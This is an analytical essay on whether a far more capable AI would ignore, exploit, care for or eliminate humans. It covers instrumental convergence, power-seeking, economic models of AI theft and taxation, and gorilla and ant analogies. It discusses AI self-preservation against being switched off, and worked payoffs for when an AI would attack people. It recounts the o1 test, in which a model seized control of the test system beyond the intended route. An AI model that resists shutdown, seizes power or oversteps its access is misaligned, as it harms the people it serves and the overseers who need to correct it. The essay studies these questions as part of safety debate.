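The first premise is part of instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. This thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals such as survival and gaining resources. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces an exchange in which a biologist questioned this. The biologist wrote that species compete because of billions of years of selection for reproduction, and that nothing similar need be true of AI. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goal, but he cited Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gain resources whatever its goal was.

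Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the thesis mathematically in 2021. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they define a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of goals. They prove that, in many environments, the best course of action for a randomly chosen reward function tends to lead to high-power situations.

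Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on is its best choice three times out of four. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and staying on does not by itself harm anyone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly selected desires bias a rational agent towards some choices, such as leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but he doesn't find a general bias towards power. One critic replied that Gallow compares individual plans, when the important question is whether the best plan usually starts with getting better technology. According to the critic, that could be true even if a particular plan that starts this way is no more likely to be best than a particular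 plan that doesn't.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this may not help much in predicting behaviour, because it is often impossible to tell which option offers more power, such as running a bank or running an army, without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Whatever an agent's goal, no position would serve it better than being able to bring about any outcome it liked. This counts against the relative-capability claim, because the further an AI is ahead of humans, the closer it is likely to be to that position.

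In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent might not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Those who predict a catastrophe have to show that AIs would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

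Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be misaligned to some extent, but misalignment can be as minor as caring slightly too much about green tea. He doubts that developers will build AIs that care so little about people that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to achieve their goals. One of his reasons is that language models understand moral considerations. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

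This is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do, because a system can describe people's values correctly without acting on them. But Thorstad's objection is compatible with Soares's argument, because Soares describes what an indifferent AI would do, while Thorstad asks why anyone should expect an AI to be that indifferent.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic problem. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts do not support it.

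### The Sun and the resources in space

Schmidhuber agrees that AIs will want more resources but expects them to find these in space. Axios (2017) reported his prediction that they will colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies with a calculation. He imagines that AIs build a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all its light, and asks how much they would lose by leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, so the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is

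π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

With *R* = 6.4 million metres and *d* = 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, so Yudkowsky's figures are correct. He argues that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Arnault would have to want to, and an AI would likewise need some reason to leave the hole.

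Schmidhuber uses the same fraction to argue that space has far more to offer AIs than Earth does. But according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he doesn't expect the rest of the light to keep escaping. If AIs come to use nearly all the Sun's light, life on Earth will depend on whether they let some of it through. Seeking resources in space wouldn't take AIs far from Earth, either. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth and is only eight light-minutes away.

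An AI that enclosed the Sun would not necessarily freeze the Earth, although Soares says it would. The shell would have to give off the energy it had used, probably as infrared radiation, and some of that would still warm the Earth. Yudkowsky's version of the argument allows for this. People would still be in serious trouble, because crops can't grow in infrared light.

The figure of half a billionth applies only once the AI has the rest of the Sun's output. An AI that began on Earth would first need the planet's metals, power stations and launch sites, and leaving people their share of these could mean giving up a large part of what it had. Sparing Earth would later take only a tiny share of its resources, but people would have to survive until then. An AI with an insatiable goal would also have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently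 out of reach.

### Goals that an AI could satisfy

An AI would want all the Sun's light only if it always had a use for more. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) notes that some goals are easy to satisfy and that others concern only the near future. She also doubts that useful AI systems have to pursue a goal by every available means. An AI built to make Walmart as profitable as possible might plan and forecast well without ever considering manipulating everyone's brains, because it was designed to act like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. She thinks buyers may prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

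An AI with a modest goal can still want a lot of resources. Suppose it has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees for a century. One generator might give it a 99 per cent chance of success, and a second might raise this to 99.9 per cent. If the AI wants the highest possible chance, it will always have a use for another generator, or for more guards around the ones it has. It will be satisfied with what it has only if it is also willing to accept some risk of failure.

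Yudkowsky argues that commercial pressure will work against such easygoing AIs. If one of OpenAI's systems escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI on harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a way to control the system running the test, and started a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer.

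That model went well beyond the route its testers had intended, but it did so to finish the task they had set. Yudkowsky's other example is the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn although it has no emotions. Stockfish doesn't try to get a faster computer, because it considers only chess moves. An AI can therefore be persistent in a task without seeking resources outside it. Commercial pressure could also favour restraint, since customers pay for the computing power an AI uses and would rather it didn't use ten times as much as the job requires.

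Yudkowsky's better argument is that easygoing AIs would not protect people from more ambitious ones. If a hundred superintelligent AIs each limited itself to a few gigawatts and one did not, that one could still take the rest of the sunlight unless something stopped it. An easygoing AI might even build a more ambitious one to save itself work. People would be safe only if the easygoing AIs cared enough about them to restrain the ambitious one, or at least saw it as a danger to themselves.

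### Whether an AI would bother to remove people

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. This is true of harm that people suffer because someone wants their labour. An AI that needed technicians would have a reason to stop them from leaving, while an AI with its own robots could let them go. But it could still have a use for the land they lived on, or worry about what they would do next.

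Barnett also doubts that an AI could ever kill humans without any risk or loss to itself. People might fight back, and the AI might not gain enough to make a fight worthwhile. Yudkowsky has described how an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone within days or weeks, before anyone knew there was a threat. If that is possible, the AI would risk and lose almost nothing, but critics question whether such technology can exist.

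The AI would gain from removing people if the resources it obtained and the danger it avoided were worth more to it than what it lost in the attack plus any value it placed on their lives. A more capable AI would lose less in an attack, but people would also pose less danger to it. Suppose the AI puts no value on human life and has no use for anything people have. At first, people could do it 20 units of damage, but it would lose 30 by attacking, so it holds back. Later, they could do 10 units of damage and it would lose 5 by attacking, so it attacks. Later still, they could do no damage and it would lose 1 by attacking, so it leaves them alone.

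With these numbers, the relative-capability claim correctly predicts a middle period of danger followed by neglect. But if the AI would also gain 2 units from using the land and energy people held, it would still attack at the end.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the danger people pose to an AI in its most general form, arguing that their ability to override the AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal is. It concedes that showing the direction of this pressure without its strength yields "an incentive, not a prediction". *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rational agents don't need to preserve their goals. If so, an AI has less reason to stop people from changing its goals, though it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

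Soares worries that even if humans alone are no match for a superintelligent AI, they might build a second one that could compete with it. He thinks the first AI would probably find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it builds from whatever they create next. One objection is that the AI could build stronger successors far faster than people could build rivals, so it would have more reason to worry about its successors.

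The AI could also prevent rivals without killing anyone. Guarding or destroying the few factories that make advanced chips would be much less work than killing eight billion people. The possibility of a rival therefore gives an AI a good reason to take away people's ability to build one, but a weaker reason to kill them. An AI that took away this ability would not be leaving people alone, though they might survive.

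### Whether slight concern would be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that a misaligned AI might still care about people a little, and that this could be enough for it to spare them because doing so would use such a small share of its resources. In a discussion of Soares's argument, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent rather than 99 per cent. Another participant estimated a 40 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they show that people who take the danger of AI seriously disagree about whether AI would cause human extinction.

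Whether slight concern for people protects them depends on how the AI weighs it against everything else it values. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips values humanity's survival as much as a quadrillion of them. Making a one-gram steel paperclip takes roughly 25,000 joules, so the sunlight that falls on Earth in less than three minutes carries enough energy to make a quadrillion. The AI would therefore take the sunlight. A fixed value like this protects people less as the AI finds more productive uses for what they have, which is why the alignment that Mohseni's model requires approaches 1 as capability grows.

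If the AI devoted a fixed share of its resources to people, as some rich donors do to charity, even a millionth would be about 2,000 times what it would give up by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. An AI might behave this way if it had many aims, each of which mattered less the better it was satisfied. Christiano's hope is much more plausible for such an AI than for one with a single insatiable goal.

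Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given away around $100 million by one estimate, which is over a million times $77. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault gave it to causes he cared about. Another objection is that about two billion people could ask for $77 before Arnault's money ran out, whereas there is only one Earth, and its people would be asking to keep what they already have. That makes their request more reasonable by human standards, but it would sway an AI only if the AI shared those standards. The AI might also see the Earth as one of billions of things it could spend half a billionth of its income on.

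AI systems might pick up a little concern for humans from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. They might respect people who already exist, even if they had no wish to create more. Soares doubts that this would last. He thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might also care about the wrong thing. If it valued a particular pattern of human brain activity, for example, it could produce far more of that pattern on chips than in living people.

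The argument from curiosity has the same weakness. Schmidhuber has argued that an AI whose overriding aim was to find simple explanations for what it observed would value humans, because they produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that such an AI could do better without humans, who would be an inefficient source of interesting observations. It could instead build vast numbers of devices that each turned a simple starting number into complicated data, and then find the explanation by looking up the number.

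An AI that cared about people could keep them alive without leaving them the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive today. That is about a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on Earth, but it covers only what human bodies use. Humanity currently uses about 25 times as much energy for heating, transport and industry, and crops store only a small part of the light that reaches them. If an AI took the rest of the sunlight, it would have to keep people warm, grow their food and maintain their air, so they would depend on its constant attention to survive.

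## Ruling, keeping and caring for a weaker party

People ignore some weaker species, depend on some and compete with others, but they also milk cows, breed wheat and care for pet dogs. An AI far more capable than humans could likewise rule them, farm them or look after them.

Such relationships differ in whether the stronger party gains anything from the weaker one and whether it values the weaker party's welfare for its own sake. A stronger party that does neither is indifferent. In exploitation, the stronger party gains, gives the weaker party's welfare no weight, and takes more than it could if the weaker party were free to refuse. In care, it values the weaker party's welfare and would go on doing so if it gained nothing. Domestication is a lasting relationship in which the stronger party gains and also controls how the weaker one reproduces, whether or not it values the weaker one's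 welfare. A farmer has no concern for the welfare of wheat, but most dog owners care about their dogs.

### Why an exploiter might hold back

An AI that cared only about its own gain could still have reasons not to take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He works through four cases, each with less protection for humans than the last.

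In the first case, humans can punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity or computing power. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft, so it will trade if it expects humans to punish it for stealing. But they will do so only if they lose less from punishing the theft than from the theft itself. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 6 from punishing it, they would punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they tolerate the theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive. The model covers only one theft, though, and people who expected many more might punish the first at a loss to discourage the rest.

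In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but there are equally strong AIs nearby, and people can move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The AI can now skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets in one period by stealing, *T* what it gets by skimming, and *s* what it gets in each later period once people have left. Its discount factor, δ, is how much it values a unit of income one period from now compared with a unit today. It will skim if

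*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, an AI that skims gets 4 less now and 4 more in every later period, so it will skim if δ is at least 0.5. People benefit only if the rival takes less than the AI they are fleeing. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. The AIs could also collude, leaving people with nowhere better to go.

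In the third case, a single AI rules and people cannot leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay in power gains from his subjects' prosperity because he can tax it year after year. If the AI took everything, people would have little reason to produce more. The condition is the same as before, except that *T* is now a tax and *s* is what the AI can take from people who have mostly given up producing. With the same numbers, an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.5 would tax people rather than take everything. They would survive but get nothing in return for the tax. The AI might commit to a fixed rate, because people who trusted it would produce more.

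Thompson expects AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected to last forever could still want its zinc now if it could triple its resources every year by reinvesting them. A unit of zinc next year would then be worth a third as much to it as a unit today, and the AI in the example would steal.

Some researchers want to give AI systems short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI would have no reason to spare people for later. His warning applies to an AI already strong enough to rob everyone, but an AI with short-term goals would be less likely to spend years becoming that strong.

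In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can then pay people in advance for zinc they promise to make. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. The AI will pay if the purchase, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and putting its effort elsewhere. If the purchase would be worth 5 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 4, the AI will pay only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, and they go on living at subsistence.

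Thompson describes humanity's welfare as worsening from case to case, yet people get the best payoff in the model in the last case, where they are paid in advance, while people who are taxed get nothing back. The last case looks so favourable partly because the game ends when people deliver the zinc. A real AI could then take back any payment they hadn't already consumed. It could also force them to work. Thompson thinks enslavement fits naturally into his framework, and an owner does have a reason to keep slaves alive. But people can't bargain by refusing to work if an AI can force them to do it.

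He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, humans have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Whether human output stays worth having

All four cases assume that people make something the AI wants and can't get more easily another way. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for zinc. That argument leaves out the land and energy people use, as the earlier example of repairs and reports showed. In his scenario, the AI can trade with a captive population, tax it or steal from it, but can't replace it.

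Suppose the AI could make a single payment of 20 to remove people and install machines that yield 8 in every period, starting at once. Taxing people still yields 6 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 30 in total and replacement is worth 20 after the payment, so the AI keeps the people. With a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 120 and replacement 140, so it removes them. Patience protects people from theft in Thompson's model, but here it makes the AI more willing to pay to replace them. People could therefore lose everything even if not all three of Thompson's conditions hold, because a patient AI could remove them.

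He also considers an AI whose activities harm people as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay the AI to cause less damage. They would be willing to pay more to prevent greater damage, but they would need to have something the AI wanted.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how human output could lose its value as owners of capital rent AI workers instead of employing people. Both it and *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, warn that governments might then neglect their citizens, as some oil-funded governments do. *Position* cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty.

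That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. So rulers can provide for people whose work they hardly need. But these rulers share a country and a religion with their subjects, and have to worry about revolt. An AI that had no concern for people and nothing to fear from them would have neither reason to provide for them.

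### Bees, crops and dogs

Honeybees are in much the same position as Thompson's taxed population. Beekeepers today take honey but leave enough for the colony to survive the winter, or replace it with sugar syrup. Until the nineteenth century, many kept bees in straw hives and killed the whole colony with sulphur fumes to get at the honey. Hives with removable frames then made it much easier to take the honey and keep the bees, so beekeepers could stop killing colonies without becoming any fonder of bees.

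Many beekeepers now earn much of their income from pollination. Every February they truck hives to California's almond orchards, where most trees need pollen from another variety. But growers can plant self-fertile almonds, which need far fewer bees. If those trees replaced the others, growers would have much less reason to pay for hives, and the bees' skill at pollination would no longer protect them, even though they would be as good at it as before.

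Beekeepers have only partial control over how bees reproduce. They breed and sell queens, but a queen usually mates in flight with drones from other colonies, and a colony can swarm and nest in a hollow tree. Farmers have far more control over crops. Cultivated wheat keeps its seed on the stalk until harvest instead of scattering it as wild wheat does. Maize seeds stay wrapped in a husk and rarely spread without human help. Both plants cover far more land than their wild ancestors did, so by numbers alone domestication has been a great success for them.

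However, a large population does not imply good welfare. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but breeders have made those raised for meat grow so fast that many have trouble walking. An AI that controlled human reproduction and kept people for a particular purpose could likewise maintain a large population with miserable lives.

Being loved doesn't fully solve this problem. Owners of pedigree bulldogs are often devoted to them, but breeders have given the dogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, and such large heads that many puppies have to be born by caesarean. By contrast, most of the world's dogs probably roam freely and choose their own mates, but they live largely on what people throw away and get much less care than pets do.

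### How one microbe lost its mitochondria

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, show how long an unequal partnership can last when neither side cares about the other. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that 1,000 to 3,000 of the bacterial genes then disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. Cells now make more than 95 per cent of their mitochondria's proteins outside the mitochondria, according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*. Mitochondria still divide, but they depend on the host for most of the machinery. The host generally can't live without mitochondria either, so they have kept their place in the cell while losing almost all their independence.

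The known exceptions are a group of single-celled organisms that live in animals' guts. Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues sequenced the genome of one of them, *Monocercomonoides*, which came from a chinchilla, and found none of the genes that mark the presence of mitochondria. Mitochondria need oxygen to produce most of their energy, and the gut contains little of it. *Monocercomonoides* gets its energy by breaking down food elsewhere in the cell.

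Losing that job was not enough to make mitochondria disappear, since many other microbes that live without much oxygen have kept shrunken versions of them, some of which produce no energy. These usually still help to build iron–sulphur clusters, small structures that many essential proteins need. An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes, originally from bacteria, for another way to build the clusters. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* argues that this probably happened before the lineage lost its mitochondria, because its closest known relative outside the group has similar genes and still has a remnant of the organelle.

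A partner that does several jobs can survive the loss of most of them, so mitochondria don't always disappear even when a cell replaces them in this second job. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* seems to build its clusters elsewhere in the cell, but it keeps a mitochondrial remnant that probably makes compounds it needs to form cysts.

Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found that two relatives of *Monocercomonoides* also lack mitochondria. They date the loss to about 100 million years ago and treat it as a single event, which makes it extremely rare. That rarity is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI would go on needing people, but the microbe's ancestors acquired the right genes by chance, and an AI that found its dependence on humans inconvenient could deliberately try to end it.

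### A mother and her baby

Care is the only one of these relationships that could protect people after they had stopped being useful. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the case for it at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Mothers have evolved instincts that make it hard to ignore a crying child, and he proposed that researchers try to build similar instincts into AI, though he admitted he didn't know how.

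One problem is that a baby influences its mother but doesn't control her. It can wake her at night, but it can't choose its own medicine or decide where the family lives. Parents also usually want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, while people looked after by a far superior AI might remain in its care permanently. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

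Maternal care also evolved because mothers pass on their genes through their children. Nothing comparable has tied an AI's success to people's survival, although developers could try to create such a link by copying only the systems that treat people well. Even human parental care sometimes fails, and many parents have abandoned infants during famines. For people to be safe, an AI's care would have to be more reliable than that and last as the AI changed.

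Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people under a perfectly benevolent AI would be unfree even if it never interfered with them. He starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of their interests. A pet with a kind owner may run around the house all day, but only because the owner allows it. On this view, people would also have a strong incentive to keep the AI happy.

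An AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow accepts that this would help, but thinks people would be free only if they could stop the AI when it failed to convince them. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them wouldn't satisfy him, because it still could. Babies are unfree in the same sense, and nobody thinks their mothers wrong them, but babies grow out of it. Sparrow gives people a good reason to want more than care, but he doesn't show that a caring AI would be no better for them than an indifferent one.

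### What ants could ask of humans

A caring AI would still have to know what people wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sets aside the problem of making an AI willing to help. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks what instructions from the ants would have turned out well. He answers in seven short memoirs by the humans.

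In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they are helpless when an epidemic kills the colonies. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, but killing anteaters is what satisfies them, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. Some ants get eaten. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm.

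The next three memoirs add safeguards. In one, humans may study the world in their spare time but must keep to their old tasks. In another, they may only tell the ants what they have learned. In the third, they may act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. A deadly fungus arrives in each memoir, and the humans identify it or understand roughly what it is but cannot stop it. When limited to actions ants would recognise, for instance, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand it.

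In the sixth, the humans may do anything except change the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The council members disagree about this and cannot ask the ants.

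The memoirs suggest a trade-off. If the ants limit humans to actions the ants can understand, they miss out on most of the help humans could give, but if they remove the limit, humans end up deciding what is good for the ants. Conitzer thinks people could face the same choice with a superintelligent AI, because its best options might involve ideas they couldn't understand. He says it would then matter a great deal whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to an AI that was better than they are at discovering those facts.

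He acknowledges that AI might be only moderately smarter than people, who could then follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He doubts this, and points out that quantum physics is still counterintuitive a century after its discovery. He also thinks that a few superhuman abilities could make AI dangerous long before it surpassed people as far as people surpass ants, and that existing research on controlling AI may be better suited to that earlier stage.

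Humans can often judge a result without understanding how it came about, which gives them an advantage over Conitzer's ants. A patient who knows no pharmacology can tell a doctor that she wants to walk without pain, and judge whether the treatment worked. People could instruct a superior AI in the same way, as long as they could recognise what they had asked for and reverse it if they didn't like it. This would have worked for the fungus, since even an ant might notice that its colony had stopped dying. It would help much less with decisions like the council's, because the ants could not have known what they were choosing until they were on the spaceship.

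## What can be learned from one intelligent species

Comparisons with ants, bees and dogs describe how humans treat less intelligent species. Many people infer from these examples that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans, because humans are the most intelligent species and came to dominate the others. This contradicts the prediction that a far superior AI would ignore people, although both predictions rely on the behaviour of one species, humans.

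### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The AI researcher Stuart Russell named this worry the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell on the outcome for gorillas: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The gorilla problem is whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

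In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar argument, which he calls the second species argument. He expects AIs to become better than people at the kinds of tasks that give people control of the world. If those AIs "don't want to obey us", he writes, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful" species.

Ngo argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large, long-term goals, and that these goals will by default conflict with what people want. The history of humans and gorillas is mainly relevant to his last step, that AIs with these abilities and goals would gain control.

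AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives a simpler version that relies more on the human example. In this version, humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" surpassed those abilities, humans would lose control of the future. The page quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose one-line summary is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He likes the argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

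The argument can support the conclusion that a more intelligent AI would have the power to decide what happened to people, or that it would use this power as badly as humans have often used theirs. Russell's remark about gorillas concerns the first conclusion, since people could allow gorillas a good future or a bad one.

### How much one case can settle

Suppose a species much more intelligent than the others on its planet has some fixed chance of coming to dominate them. Humans provide one trial and one success. To estimate the chance, a statistician combines that result with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value seemed beforehand.

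A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It works roughly as if the statistician had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of another success is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

| Prior | Estimate before any trial | After 1 success in 1 trial | After 10 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
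| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The uniform prior treats every possible chance that intelligence leads to dominance as equally plausible. Beta(0.1, 0.1) suits someone who suspects that a law of nature makes intelligence lead to dominance either almost always or almost never. A single success then makes "almost always" much more likely. Beta(5, 5) suits someone who expects luck and circumstances to matter a lot, and one success hardly changes that person's estimate.

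All three people started from the same estimate and saw the same evidence, but their final estimates range from 0.55 to 0.92. For someone who thought dominance unlikely, with a prior of Beta(1, 9), the estimate would rise only from 0.10 to 0.18. Even with the uniform prior, the 95 per cent range for the true chance of dominance runs from 16 to 99 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that AI would be another trial of the same kind. But humans are social primates with hands, and no stronger species supervised their rise or supplied their food. AI systems run in buildings people own, on electricity people provide. If the human case has only an even chance of being a guide to the AI case, and the estimate would otherwise be 0.50, the uniform prior gives 0.58 instead of 0.67.

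Selection also limits what a species can learn from its own success, because a species that never got beyond simple tools would not write about why it dominates its planet. Suppose intelligent species come to dominate 900 of every 1,000 planets in one galaxy, but only 10 of every 1,000 in another. If only dominant species ask the question, everyone who asks it in either galaxy will find that their own species succeeded. That finding gives them no reason to think they live in one galaxy rather than the other, so the estimate stays at 0.50.

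Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Some hold that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. The first galaxy has 90 times as many species asking the question, so on this view the fact that anyone is asking is evidence for it and raises the estimate back to 0.67. A species also does not have to be dominant to ask. If an AI took control of the Earth and left some people alive, they would still wonder how it had happened.

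### The same problem in the search for alien life

Astronomers face this difficulty when they estimate how common life is in the universe. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet became habitable, but this may be weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems. Intelligence took about four billion more years to evolve. If it usually takes that long, observers will exist only on planets where life began early, even if such planets are rare.

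In 2012 the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner used Bayesian methods to analyse what life's early start on Earth implies about how common life is, and found that the result depended heavily on the prior. The early start was some evidence that life is common, but it was also consistent with life being extremely rare.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the late arrival of intelligence on Earth suggests that it rarely evolves. Humans appeared when the Earth had perhaps a billion habitable years left. Carter thought this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually evolved quickly, but unsurprising if it typically took much longer than a star lasts and succeeded only rarely. In 2020, the astronomer David Kipping analyzed the early start of life and the late arrival of intelligence together, and found odds of at least three to one that life starts quickly,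 but only three to two that intelligence is rare.

These researchers learned more from one planet by asking when things happened as well as whether they did. We can also ask when humans became dominant. People with brains about as large as today's have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were probably no more than a few million of them. Their numbers grew enormously after some began farming about 12,000 years ago. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals.

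Human brains didn't improve on anything like that scale. This supports an objection on the AI Impacts page, that humans dominate more because they can communicate and store knowledge in their culture than because each of them is clever. But the objection has limits, since hunters with no farms or writing probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas. Even if the objection is right, it gives little reassurance about AI, because AI systems learn from much of what people have written, and copies of one system could pass on what they learn far faster than people can teach each other.

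Campanella (2024) compares the arrival of advanced AI, as a second highly intelligent species, to the arrival of an extraterrestrial civilisation. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* uses the writer Kevin Kelly's phrase "artificial aliens" for machines that think in ways people cannot. Kelly's point makes the human example look even less useful, since minds very unlike human ones might also want very different things.

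The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the comparison fails for another reason. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, he argues that people would be right to fear aliens much smarter than themselves, because the aliens would almost certainly have evolved by natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness. People build AI for their own purposes, so he sees no reason to expect it to be selfish.

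### Whether AI would have human motives

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, makes the same objection to the argument from human dominance. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Human reasoning comes with urges to dominate rivals and collect resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped the human brain.

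The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2019. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary, Zador and LeCun think AI won't develop such drives, however intelligent it becomes, because natural selection did not produce it.

If these writers are right, human history shows what intelligence and evolved ambition do together, so it is not a reliable basis for predicting what intelligence would do alone.

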